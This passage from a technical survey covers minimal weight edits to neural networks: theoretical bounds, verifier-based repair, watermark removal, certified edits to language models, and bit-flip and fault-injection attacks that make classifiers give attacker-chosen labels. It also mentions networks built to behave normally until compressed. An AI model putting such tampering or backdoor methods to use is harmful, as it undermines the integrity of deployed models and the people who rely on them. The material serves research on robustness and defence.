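The formula also shows why the rank of the edit is at most the number of altered inputs, however large the keep set is. Only the altered inputs have nonzero columns in M, and multiplying by R⁺ cannot raise the rank. The rank is also at most that of R, so an edit that alters thousands of inputs still has low rank if their values at that layer vary in only a few directions.

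In the table above, each row is a multiple of the other, so the edit has rank one even though it changes every output weight. For a single altered input, an entry of ΔW is zero only if its row needs no change or its column matches a zero in the usable part of r. Neither is common in a layer where most units are active. By contrast, minimising the L1 cost of flipping one answer, with no keep set, requires changing only one weight in the same layer.

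Inputs must be counted carefully in a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. Wurm points out that changing one stored weight changes every connection that uses it. Evans and Tanner cover these layers by giving R a column for each patch. One altered image then contributes many columns, so the smallest edit can have a rank well above one.

### What remains for ReLU networks

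The exact formula requires the part of the network after the edited layer to be locally invertible, meaning that one can work back from the new logits to values at the layer. In a smooth network, this condition holds if small changes at the layer can move the logits in every direction. Many different layer values may then give the same logits. Picking one of them gives an edit that works, but a smaller edit may exist.

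A ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so a negative sum cannot be recovered from its output. The theorem still applies if all the sums are positive before and after the edit, because the ReLU then leaves them unchanged. In other cases, including layers that pool several values into one, an editor can choose a set of layer values that produces the new logits, and the formula then gives an upper limit on the smallest cost.

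The smallest edit to the first layer of the eight-weight classifier can be found by hand. On the input (3, 4), the sums at the two hidden units are −5 and 2. For label 1 to win by 0.2, the output of unit 1 must exceed that of unit 2 by 0.1, and the nearest sums that achieve this are 0.1 and 0. The sums must therefore change by (5.1, −2), which has an L2 norm of 5.48. Dividing by the L2 norm of the input, which is 5, gives an edit with an L2 norm of 1.10, smaller than the 1.48 needed in the output layer.

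The gradient formula instead puts the whole edit on unit 2, at an L1 cost of 0.42, because unit 1 is off and a tiny change to its weights has no effect. That edit only switches unit 2 off, which leaves the logits tied.

An inactive unit whose sum is −s stays off as long as the L2 change to its incoming weights is less than s ÷ ‖r‖, which is 5 ÷ 5 = 1 for unit 1. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, extend limits of this kind through many layers. Their limits depend on which units are off for each input rather than on a single worst-case constant for the whole network.

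### A bound for edits to any number of layers

The second result does without invertibility. It assumes that the logits cannot change too fast as the weights move. More precisely, there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for a given input the p-norm of the change in the logits is at most L times the p-norm of the edit. An edit δ that flips the answer must then satisfy

> γ ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) × L × ‖δ‖ₚ

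where γ is the original margin.

To see why, let a be the change in the winning logit and b the change in the logit that overtakes it. A flip requires b − a to be at least γ. This difference is at most 2^((p−1)/p) times the p-norm of the pair (a, b), and it reaches that bound when the winning logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. The norm of the pair is at most the norm of the change in all the logits, which is at most L times the size of the edit.

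The factor is √2 for the L2 cost and 2 for the L∞ cost. For the L1 cost it is 1, because pushing one logit down by 2 closes the gap as much as pushing one down and another up by 1 each. The bound then becomes

> L1 cost ≥ γ ÷ L

As long as the logits respond linearly, the L1 version of L can be found by summing, for each weight, the absolute rates at which it changes the logits, and taking the largest sum. An output weight changes only one logit, so its sum is the absolute value of its entry in the margin's gradient. For an edit to the output layer alone, the bound therefore equals the exact minimum, which is γ divided by the largest absolute entry in that gradient.

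A weight in an earlier layer can change every logit, which makes the bound weaker. Suppose that raising one weight in a ten-label classifier lowers the winning logit by 1 per unit and raises the other nine by 1. The margin falls by 2 per unit, but the absolute changes in the logits add up to 10. If this weight has both the largest total and the largest gradient entry, the bound is one fifth of the value given by the gradient formula. Evans and Tanner's experiments use the L2 cost, so they do not show how loose the L1 bound is in practice.

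The bound limits the L0 count only if there is also a limit on how far each weight can move. Without that limit, a single weight could account for the whole L1 cost. If no weight can change by more than c, an edit to k weights has an L1 cost of at most k × c, so k must be at least γ ÷ (L × c). For example, with γ = 10, L = 5 and c = 0.1, a flip requires changing at least 20 weights.

For edits to several layers, L can hold only within a limited range of weights, so the bound rules out only edits that stay in that range. For example, if a signal x passes through two weights in a row, the output is w₂w₁x. Its rate of change with respect to w₁ is w₂x, which has no upper limit unless w₂ does.

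*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit constant for networks whose weights are at most B in absolute value. For a ReLU network, the constant includes the factor 2 × B × (largest layer width), all raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. With nine hidden layers of 32 units and B = 1, that factor alone is 64⁹, or about 18 quadrillion. A guarantee with such a large constant would cover only extremely small edits, so a useful bound must account for the particular network and input.

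### Tests on small networks

Evans and Tanner first tested the exact formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The network uses the leaky ReLU, which is invertible because it shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. For one point, they calculated the smallest edit to each layer that would put the runner-up class just ahead. They then trained each layer separately to flip the answer, with a penalty on the squared L2 cost, and repeated this at three penalty strengths.

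| Layer edited | Theoretical minimum, L2 | Smallest successful edit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

Of the fifteen attempted edits, the seven that flipped the answer all had an L2 cost at or above the theoretical minimum, and the eight that failed were all below it. In layers 4 and 5, training came within 7% of the minimum. The gaps in the other layers were larger, partly because the weakest penalty let training continue well past the flip. In layer 2, for example, the margin went from positive to −15.17.

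These minima are for one set of new logits, in which the winner loses slightly more than half the margin and the runner-up gains the same amount. Reaching these logits takes the smallest output-layer edit that flips the answer. In an earlier layer, a smaller edit might flip the answer by producing different logits, so the first four figures are not necessarily the minima for a flip. The test turned up no smaller edit, but it covered a single point in a small network.

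In a second experiment, Evans and Tanner took a ten-layer linear network with 32 units in each hidden layer, changed the label of one training point, and retrained the network with a penalty on the L2 size of the weight change. When they let training edit layers 1 to k together, the total change shrank as k grew. The true minimum cannot rise when more layers become editable, because an edit can leave the extra layers unchanged. Evans and Tanner found no closed formula for the best way to divide an edit among layers.

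They also edited one layer at a time and compared the results with the Lipschitz bound. In a linear network, L is the size of the edited layer's input times the most that the later layers together can amplify a change. No edit was smaller than the bound, and the bound varied across layers in much the same way as the edits. It was far closer to the measured sizes than a worst-case constant would suggest. Evans and Tanner repeated the experiment on networks with ReLU and tanh units.

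An earlier bound for single-layer edits, in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), calculates the amplification by multiplying the norms of the later weight matrices. This assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as possible. For the linear network, Evans and Tanner multiply the matrices first and then take the norm of this product, which is never larger than the product of the norms and is often much smaller.

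### Estimates for larger networks

The main application Evans and Tanner have in mind is a network trained to behave normally until a user compresses it. They ask how far the user can compress the network without changing an answer. In one test, they prune ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, by setting its smallest weights to zero.

For one image, the original margin was 2.55 and the estimate of L was about 564. At 10% sparsity (10% of the weights set to zero), the right-hand side of the bound was 1.61, which is less than the margin, so the bound ruled out a change of label. At 12% it was 10.76, and the bound no longer ruled out a change, though the label stayed the same. The label changed at 17%, when the right-hand side was 72.87, about 29 times the margin.

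That factor of 29 reflects more than the looseness of the bound. The bound covers every possible edit of a given size, while pruning selects weights because they are small, regardless of their effect on this image. An edit chosen to reduce the margin could flip the answer with a much smaller L2 norm than pruning did. The result also applies to only one image, so protecting a keep set would require calculating the bound for every input in it and using the lowest.

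The guarantee at 10% also depends on the estimate of L. Evans and Tanner estimate it with about ten rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly adjusts a direction of weight change towards the one that moves the logits most. Apart from numerical error, each round gives a value no higher than the true one, so stopping early can make L too low and the bound too optimistic. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, warn that power iteration does not guarantee soundness in programs that certify robustness to changes in the input, and the same problem arises for changes in the weights.

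Power iteration also measures sensitivity only at the network's current weights. The logits may be more sensitive to weight changes at some point between those weights and the pruned ones. Evans and Tanner describe the threshold as provable under their assumptions, but a strict certificate would need an upper bound on L over all weights the edit could reach.

They then applied both methods to Phi-2, a language model in which the matrices they compressed have rank at most 2,560. Since the rest of the model is not invertible, they replaced it with a linear approximation at the current weights. They estimated from this that the rank could be reduced to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the samples they considered. The Lipschitz bound gave a more conservative estimate of about 2,100. Both methods use L2 costs. The estimates suggested that later layers are more sensitive than earlier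 ones.

The figure of 1,900 is not a certificate, because the linear approximation can miss changes in which units are active. The gradient formula missed such a change in the eight-weight classifier and underestimated the cost. The approximation can also overestimate the cost if an inactive unit switches on partway and flips the answer early. Evans and Tanner call it a tool for sensitivity analysis. Their figure of 2,100 has a sounder theoretical basis, but it too is only as reliable as the value of L used to compute it.

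### Separate limits for separate weights

A single constant L treats every weight as if it were as influential as the worst one. For L1 costs, there is a natural alternative, which is to give each weight its own coefficient cᵢ and bound the change in the output by

> c₁|δ₁| + c₂|δ₂| + … + cₙ|δₙ|

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves an inequality of this form for a ReLU network constructed for a mathematical argument. The coefficients range from 0 for one output weight to 2 for the weights into the hidden units. Moving the output by 1 therefore requires changes totaling at least 0.5 if only those incoming weights are edited, or at least 1 if only the output bias is edited. The inequality holds for all inputs between 0 and 1 and all edited weights between −2 and 2.

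Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, use the same idea to certify edits to the output layers of real language models. They multiply the largest permitted change to each editable output weight by the largest absolute value of the hidden feature that weight acts on, then add up these products separately for the winning token and each competitor. If the winner's sum plus the competitor's is smaller than the margin in every case, no combination of the permitted changes can flip the prediction.

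Eamaz and Soltanalian selected 27,550 output weights in OLMoE-1B-7B this way. Users may reverse the sign of any of these weights, or set any of them to zero, in any combination. The margins used to select the weights came from a limited sample, so Eamaz and Soltanalian then tested the guarantee on 8,192 new stretches of text. In one version of the model, four stretches failed the test, which gave an upper limit of 0.217% on the risk that some permitted edit changes a prediction on new text.

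Changing thousands of carefully chosen weights can therefore be harmless, so the L0 count alone is weak evidence of an edit's effect. A weight's magnitude is also a poor guide to its importance. In SmolLM2-1.7B, with the risk limited to 1%, the margin method certified 32,768 weights, selection by an activation-based cost certified 1,024, and selection by magnitude failed at every set size tested.

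For pruning, Gonon and colleagues use their path distance to derive a coefficient for each weight in every layer. The coefficient is the sum of the absolute products of all paths through that weight. Setting several weights to zero has an effect of at most the sum of their coefficients, scaled for the size of the input as before. Computing all the coefficients for ResNet18 took 32 milliseconds. The limit applies to every input and does not require an estimate of L, but it may be far above the actual effect because it does not account for how positive and negative paths can cancel.

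In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give each weight an interval of allowed values. Their method searches for the largest set of intervals that guarantees the network will keep a required accuracy on an earlier task. A developer can then train the network on something new and move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest endpoint. The guarantee covers average accuracy, so individual answers may still change. Extending it from a sample to new data introduces a small probability of error.

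Checking a set of intervals takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. Deep networks are harder to handle because the method calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer, and these ranges widen from one layer to the next. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up with almost no freedom to change. In their tests on sequences of CIFAR-10 photographs, they trained only the last layer of ResNet18 on the later tasks.

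Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, make this problem worse. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) considers whether a worst-case limit could guarantee that a model's accept-or-reject decisions survive quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits. Such a limit multiplies together the largest possible amplification in each transformer block, and the paper concludes that it would be far too loose to be informative.

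## Computing the smallest edit with solvers and verifiers

Worst-case bounds are loose partly because they leave open which ReLU units are on. A solver can determine this by working through the possible combinations of on and off units. Once every unit's state is fixed, the output changes linearly with the weights of any one layer, so finding the smallest edit to that layer is a linear program. But the number of combinations can double with each ReLU unit the edit might affect.

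### Weights as the unknowns

A verifier is a program that takes a fixed network and either finds an input that breaks a given rule or proves that none exists. Goldberger and colleagues instead fix the input and search for weights. They allow changes to only one layer, so the layers before it always produce the same values. The changes to that layer's weights then act as the inputs of a new, smaller network, which an ordinary verifier can handle.

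In the eight-weight classifier, let w₁ and w₃ be the changes to the weights into hidden unit 1, and w₂ and w₄ the changes to the weights into hidden unit 2. On the input (3, 4), the sums at the two units become:

- hidden unit 1: 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5
- hidden unit 2: 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2

The verifier searches for four changes, each between −δ and δ, that put label 1 ahead. Any changes it finds are a working edit, and if it finds none, no edit to this layer with an L∞ cost of δ or less can work. A binary search over δ then narrows the range that contains the minimum. Trying 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875 in turn places the minimum between the last two values. The exact minimum is 5/7, or about 0.714, the value of δ at which hidden unit 1 can switch on.

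Goldberger and colleagues' query also allows equal logits, which lowers the minimum to 2/7, or about 0.286. That edit only switches off hidden unit 2. Refaeli and Katz rule out ties by requiring the new label's logit to exceed the others by a small amount.

To edit a network's output on several inputs at once, Goldberger and colleagues make one copy of the edited network per input, with the same weight changes in every copy. Verification is NP-complete, so each extra copy can make the search much slower. Editing only the output layer is easier because no ReLU follows it. They solved the L∞ version of this problem as a linear program, but for L1 they used Marabou, a slower verifier that can handle absolute values. Splitting each weight change into an increase and a decrease would have made the L1 problem linear too, once the new labels were fixed.

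### Watermarks and an aircraft controller

Goldberger and colleagues first applied the method to a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs. The network was trained on data that included 100 watermark images with unusual labels, and it was 97% accurate on ordinary digits before editing. They computed the smallest edit to the 1,500 output-layer weights that would change the label the network gave to one or more watermarks.

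| Watermarks targeted | Mean L∞ cost | Accuracy after L∞ edit | Mean L1 cost | Accuracy after L1 edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 87% | 27.95 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 79% | 51.12 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 59% | 118.09 | 86% |
| 25 | 1.86 | 9% | not computed | not computed |
| 100 | 2.18 | 5% | not computed | not computed |

The L1 cost of removing a single watermark ranged from 21.56 to 35.91. In every case, the new label was the one originally ranked second. This follows from the formulas for the output layer, where all competing labels use the same hidden values, so the label with the smallest gap needs the smallest edit. One L1 edit aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of the 100, so the costs for separate watermarks do not simply add up.

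Each figure is a minimum over edits to the output layer alone, so it is an upper bound on the size of edit needed to remove the watermark. In the eight-weight classifier, the smallest L∞ edit to the output layer has size just over 1, while an edit of size 0.714 is enough in the first layer. A vendor who relied on the output-layer figure could overestimate how well a watermark would survive.

The second application was a bug in ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One network broke a rule about when to advise a weak turn or no turn. The rule covers infinitely many inputs, so Goldberger and colleagues used a loop:

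1. Find the smallest edit that corrects every known bad input.
2. Use a verifier to check the rule on the edited network.
3. If the verifier finds another bad input, add it to the list and start again from the original weights.

If the loop ends, its last edit is the smallest in that layer that enforces the whole rule. Each round imposes only some of the requirements, so the size of its edit is a lower limit on the size of a full repair, even if the loop has not finished.

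Goldberger and colleagues stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third edit. The first two edits each changed one output weight and the third changed two, all by roughly 0.003 or less. It was feasible to compute a tiny edit for three inputs but not to prove that the edit worked on every input.

### Searching across layers

If two layers can change, the unknown weight changes in one multiply those in the other, and the problem is no longer a standard verification query. Refaeli and Katz cut the network into parts at one or more separation layers. Their tool, 3M-DNN, tries new values for the units at each cut. It then uses the method of Goldberger and colleagues to find the smallest one-layer edit that makes the earlier part produce those values, and the smallest that makes the later part turn them into the right answer. The total L1 cost is the sum over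 the parts, and the total L∞ cost is the maximum over them.

The tool has to choose which values to propose. Refaeli and Katz restrict the choice to a grid with a fixed step and compare three ways of exploring it: random search, greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search. Greedy search starts from the original values and keeps moving to the neighbouring point that requires the smallest edit. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go, explores points that require larger edits too, in case they lead to smaller ones.

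The searches were tested on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units each. The tests used 100 problems with one misclassified image and 100 with two. Each search used a grid step of 0.5 and had 1,000 seconds per problem.

| Search | Mean L∞ cost, one image | Mean L∞ cost, two images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.197 |
| Greedy | 0.0133 | 0.0463 |
| Tree search | 0.0139 | 0.0478 |

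Greedy search and tree search did about equally well, and each beat the other on some problems. In a larger test with 2,000 single-image problems, greedy two-layer edits had a mean cost of 0.0305, compared with 0.0307 for edits to the final layer alone. Editing two layers therefore reduced the mean cost by less than 1%, but took much longer to compute than the one-layer search, which usually finished in less than a minute.

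None of these results is a proven minimum. The tool tries only grid points among the infinitely many possible values at the cut, and the best values may lie between them. The L1 cost also has several local minima, so a greedy search can stop at one that is not the lowest. Each successful proposal gives a working edit, whose cost is an upper limit on the minimum, but the search provides no lower limit.

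In a three-layer test, the tool found an edit for one image in one hour, but its L∞ cost was 0.251, higher than that of any of the 2,000 one-layer edits. Making more layers editable can never raise the true minimum, so the search had become too hard.

### Linear programs for any single layer

A weight that feeds a ReLU unit affects both whether the unit is on and what value it passes on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The value copy produces the output, but its units follow the on-off pattern of the activation copy. Editing one layer of the value copy never changes the pattern, so the output changes linearly with that layer's weights. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, each unit in the value copy replaces the curve with its tangent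 line at the input the same unit receives in the activation copy.

Sotoudeh and Thakur edit what they call a decoupled network. For any chosen layer of this network, a linear program finds the smallest L1 or L∞ edit in polynomial time or proves that no edit to that layer will work. The same one-layer problem is NP-hard in an ordinary network.

The decoupled network's minimum can differ greatly from the original network's. In the eight-weight classifier, hidden unit 2 is active for the input (3, 4), so the decoupled version passes on the unit's value even after an edit makes it negative. Lowering one of the unit's incoming weights by slightly more than 0.5 then puts label 1 ahead. In the original classifier, the ReLU outputs zero when the value is negative, and the smallest first-layer edit has an L1 cost of just over 1.75.

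Decoupling can also make the network discontinuous, so that two nearly identical inputs get quite different outputs. In an ordinary ReLU network, a unit's value is zero at the point where it switches on, so the output does not jump. In a decoupled network, the unit still switches at the old point, where its edited value may be far from zero. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's small example, the edit changes two weights, by 0.6 and 1.13, and a hidden unit switches on when the input reaches 1. The original network outputs −1 there, but the repaired network's output jumps from about −1.6 just below 1 to about −0.47 just above it.

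The second copy doubles the number of parameters, but it makes the edit easy to read. The activation copy still holds the original weights, so an auditor can subtract them from the edited copy.

In their largest experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, the image classifier with 727,626 weights, on up to 752 photographs from a collection of difficult images. SqueezeNet had classified only 18.6% of them correctly. With all 752, they found a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that two layers had none, and ran out of time on one. The repair that did the least damage took about eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning took more than an hour and lowered that accuracy by at least 13 points.

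Decoupling also makes it possible to repair whole regions of inputs. The boundaries between on-off patterns stay where they were, and within each piece they enclose, the output is linear in the input. If the output is acceptable at the corners of a piece, it is acceptable everywhere inside. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. The pieces in these slices had more than 150,000 corners, and the repair took 21 seconds.

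Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast this with the three inputs that Goldberger and colleagues repaired in several days. The tasks differed, however. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and existing methods could find the linear pieces only in one or two dimensions, so the proof covers the ten slices and not the full rule. The rule also allows either of two advisories, a choice that a linear program cannot express, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required the one that the original network had scored higher. Only the last layer could be repaired.

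### A local patch

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object to minimising weight changes. They argue that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of the change in behaviour, because changing a single weight can alter the output on every input. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds the output of a small patch network to that of the original.

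The method first finds the linear region around the faulty input, which is the set of inputs that activate the same ReLU units. A linear program then finds the correction whose largest value on that region is as small as possible. A support network confines the correction to the region by outputting 1 inside it and falling steeply to 0 outside.

In Fu and Li's example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output more than 2. In the faulty region its output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). The patch subtracts half of x₁ and half of x₂, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7 and the worst case, at (1, 1), from 3 to 2.

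Fu and Li prove that the patch always exists and that, with a steep enough support network, it leaves the output unchanged in every region that does not touch the repaired one. The output in a neighbouring region may change slightly, but not from correct to incorrect. They also prove that no other repair that is linear on the faulty region has a smaller maximum effect on the output. Minimal weight edits lack these guarantees about the network's function, but the patch makes the network grow with each repaired region. In an aircraft controller with about 3,000 parameters, each repaired region added 66 parameters on average.

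On the watermarked digit classifier, REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and kept the accuracy at 96.8%. Fu and Li report that the edits of Goldberger and colleagues lowered it to 57.1% for five watermarks and 5.1% for all 100. Those figures match the ones for the L∞ edits in the table above. The L1 edits for five watermarks had a mean accuracy of 86%, much higher than the L∞ edits but still lower than REASSURE's patch.

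For large networks, the region around an input has too many boundaries to handle, so Fu and Li attach the patch to a later layer. The locality guarantee then applies to the values at that layer. Two photographs that look nothing alike can produce similar values there, and the patch would affect both. Fu and Li used this method to correct the output of a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters on up to 50 photographs.

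### Ruling out flipped bits

A defender may want to prove that no small edit can change an answer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that store each weight as a four- or eight-bit integer. Hardware faults, accidental or deliberate, can flip a stored bit. Flipping the sign bit of an eight-bit weight, for example, turns 85 into −43. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, assumes that up to four bits may flip in any one weight or bias, and checks whether the label can change on a given input or anywhere in a small region around it.

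Flipping up to four bits of an eight-bit weight can give it 162 new values, so changing one weight in a network with 129,900 parameters can produce about 21 million altered networks, which would take too long to check separately. BFAVerifier replaces one weight at a time with an interval that contains all its possible new values, then calculates bounds on every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. If these bounds show that the current label's logit always stays the highest, the weight is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the interval in half and checks each half. This step, called reachability analysis, never marks a dangerous weight as safe, but it may fail to show that a harmless one is safe because the bounds are loose.

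The remaining weights go into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible new value for a weight has a variable that is either 0 or 1, and exactly one of these variables must be 1, so the program alters a single weight. Other whole-number variables indicate which ReLU units are on. The solver either finds a weight, a new value and an input that change the label, or proves that there are none. Such a proof shows that any successful tampering of this kind must alter at least two parameters, a lower limit on the L0 count that an L1 calculation cannot establish.

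Zhang and colleagues solved all 2,160 problems they posed for digit classifiers with 8,280 to 52,460 parameters. Of these problems, 120 involved a single image and allowed only one bit to flip in an eight-bit network. In 69 of the 120, a flip could change the image's label, even though reachability analysis had found more than 99% of the parameters in each network safe on average. In one network with five hidden layers of 50 units, the analysis found 99.9% safe, yet one flipped bit could change the label of all 20 test images. A high percentage of safe weights therefore gives little reassurance. The list of remaining weights is more useful because an operator can protect just those.

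On two larger networks, with 109,700 and 129,900 parameters, the tool settled 632 of 720 problems within an hour each. Reachability analysis took about 12 minutes for a single image and 34 minutes for a region around it. For single images, reachability analysis proved the label safe in 239 of 240 problems, and the integer program found a successful flip in the other. Most timeouts came from the largest regions. Zhang and colleagues also ran reachability analysis on a network with 6.06 million parameters, but only for a sample of up to 200 parameters per layer.

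The method does not extend easily to edits of several weights. A network with 129,900 parameters has 8.4 billion parameter pairs, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group them for efficient checking. Proving that a network is safe against changes to any one weight does not prove that it is safe against changes to two, and failing to prove safety against two would not be evidence that such an attack exists.

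### How far the guarantees now reach

The total size of a network matters less for exact computation than the number of ReLU units after the edited layer, the number of editable weights and the number of inputs. In a comparison of methods, Fu and Li ran Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program on the last layer of their 60-million-parameter AlexNet. The resulting edit corrected the output for all 50 photographs but lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 68.9%. This is the largest network discussed here with a provably smallest weight edit, though the edited layer is a tiny part of it.

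Later methods handle deeper edits and language models by proving that an edit works, but not that it is the smallest. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) calculate limits on a network's outputs as formulas in the new weights, then choose weights that keep those limits within the required range for a whole region of inputs. They edited image classifiers and BERT, an early transformer, to make their answers stable under small changes to the input. These limits are conservative, so they can exclude a smaller edit that would have worked. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar method for repairing discrimination, using intervals to cover a set of inputs around each biased case.

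*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), by the same two researchers, extends this work to Llama 3 and Qwen 3, two families of large language models. It enforces constraints on the model's gradients, which researchers use to explain its answers, but these constraints do not force a different answer on a target input. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies how closely simplified replacements for transformer blocks match the originals, in models up to Llama-3.2-3B, but only outlines how to certify an edit.

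*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) presents a solver that can prove an edit removed one behaviour and preserved another, for every sequence of tokens and for a continuous range of changes to their internal representations. This exact proof requires a piecewise-linear network, which rules out standard attention. For standard transformers, the paper instead calculates bounds layer by layer. This method allows the representations to vary in about nine times as many dimensions, and it gives the same answer as the solver where both apply. The paper also proves that no finite set of fixed tests on a model's outputs can certify that a behaviour is gone, so guaranteeing removal requires examining the weights.

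## Tampering experiments on image classifiers

Security researchers deliberately change a trained classifier's weights and count how many changes it takes to alter an answer. A successful edit gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest edit, as in Refaeli and Katz's search across layers.

### One bias, one image

Besides its incoming weights, a unit usually has a bias, a number that it adds to its weighted sum on every input. Liu, Wei and colleagues showed in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017) that changing a single bias can make a classifier give an image a wrong label chosen by the attacker. According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), they had noticed that some parameters control the output linearly.

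The simplest case is an output bias, which adds directly to one label's logit. Raising it by more than that label's deficit on an image always makes the network choose that label. Suppose label 1 in the eight-weight classifier has a bias, initially zero. Raising it to 4.1 overcomes label 2's margin of 4 on the input (3, 4). But it also adds 4.1 to label 1's logit on every other input, so every input where label 2 led by less than 4.1 changes label too, including (1, 0), where the margin was 2.

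*SNIFF* (2020) points out that the bias can also belong to a hidden unit if the unit uses ReLU or a similar activation function. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so a large enough bias can make one hidden unit outweigh all the others.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the single-bias change as suited to cases where stealth is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues' second scheme, for when stealth matters, uses gradients to select several parameters and is meant to disturb other inputs less. Zhao and colleagues report that flipping one image with the 2017 methods lowered accuracy by at least 3.86 percentage points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2.35 points on CIFAR-10. They do not specify which scheme produced these figures. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a drop of 3.86 points means 386 more errors.

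### The fault sneaking study

Zhao and colleagues wanted to change the network's labels for several images at once and do less damage. Their method minimises the size of the edit plus a penalty for each image. For a target image, the penalty is how far the highest competing logit exceeds the wanted label's logit, or zero if the wanted label leads. The penalty for an image in the keep set is calculated the same way, but with the correct label instead of the wanted one.

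The search alternates between reducing these penalties and shrinking the edit. In the L0 version, the shrinking step sets small changes to zero and leaves large ones as they are. In the L2 version, it scales all changes down by the same factor, which does not produce zeros.

The experiments used two networks of the same design, one with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and one with 79.5% on CIFAR-10. Each ends in three fully connected layers. Zhao and colleagues first edited each of these layers separately in the MNIST network, with no keep set.

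| Layer edited | Parameters in layer | Changed for 1 image | Changed for 4 images | Changed for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

They attribute the low counts in the last layer to its more direct influence on the output. In the later experiments they edited only that layer, which has 200 weights and one bias for each of the ten labels.

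### How far the counts are from the minimum

Zhao and colleagues searched for small edits that would change a network's label for one image. When the search could change both weights and biases, it changed 222 parameters. When it could change only biases, it changed 2. The first search could have made the same 2 changes, so it missed an edit with a far lower L0 count. Even the second edit was larger than necessary, because raising the wanted label's bias is enough. When the search could change only weights, it changed 236, though changing a single weight from an active hidden unit to the wanted label would be enough.

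Biases alone could flip two images but not four, because they shift the logits by the same amounts on every image. For several images, the at-most-m result better shows how many more weights the search changed than necessary. Flipping eight images imposes 72 inequalities on the last layer, nine per image. The search met them by changing 1,644 weights, so by this result an edit that changes at most 72 must also exist.

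The searches with a keep set show the trade-off between measures. "1 of 10" means one target image and nine kept images.

| Targets | L0 version: parameters changed | L0 version: L2 cost | L2 version: parameters changed | L2 version: L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1,026 | 863 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 of 10 | 1,208 | 804 | 1,432 | 344 |
| 5 of 20 | 1,606 | 498 | 1,964 | 226 |

For one target, the L0 version changed 28% fewer parameters than the L2 version, but the L2 norm of its edit was more than twice as large. The definitions predict the direction of this trade-off, but its size is weak evidence about the network because neither version found a true minimum. If any last-layer edit works for ten images, then one with at most 90 changes also works.

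In the last two rows, adding ten images to the keep set lowered the L2 cost in both versions. Zhao and colleagues found similarly that the L0 counts for one, two or four MNIST targets tended to fall as the total number of images rose from 200 to 1,000. They suggest that a larger keep set forces the edited network to stay closer to the original. That may describe how the search behaves, but adding images to a fixed set can never make the smallest possible edit smaller, because any edit that satisfies 1,000 images also satisfies any 200 of them.

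Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) later showed how much the results depend on the search method in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*. They ran several methods on the same networks with eight-bit weights, trying to give 1,000 images a chosen wrong label, one at a time.

| Search method | Mean bits flipped, CIFAR-10 | Mean bits flipped, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
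| Fine-tuning the last layer | 1,507.5 | 277,424 |
| Fault sneaking | 185.5 | 441.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' gradient scheme | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| Bai and colleagues' search | 5.6 | 7.4 |

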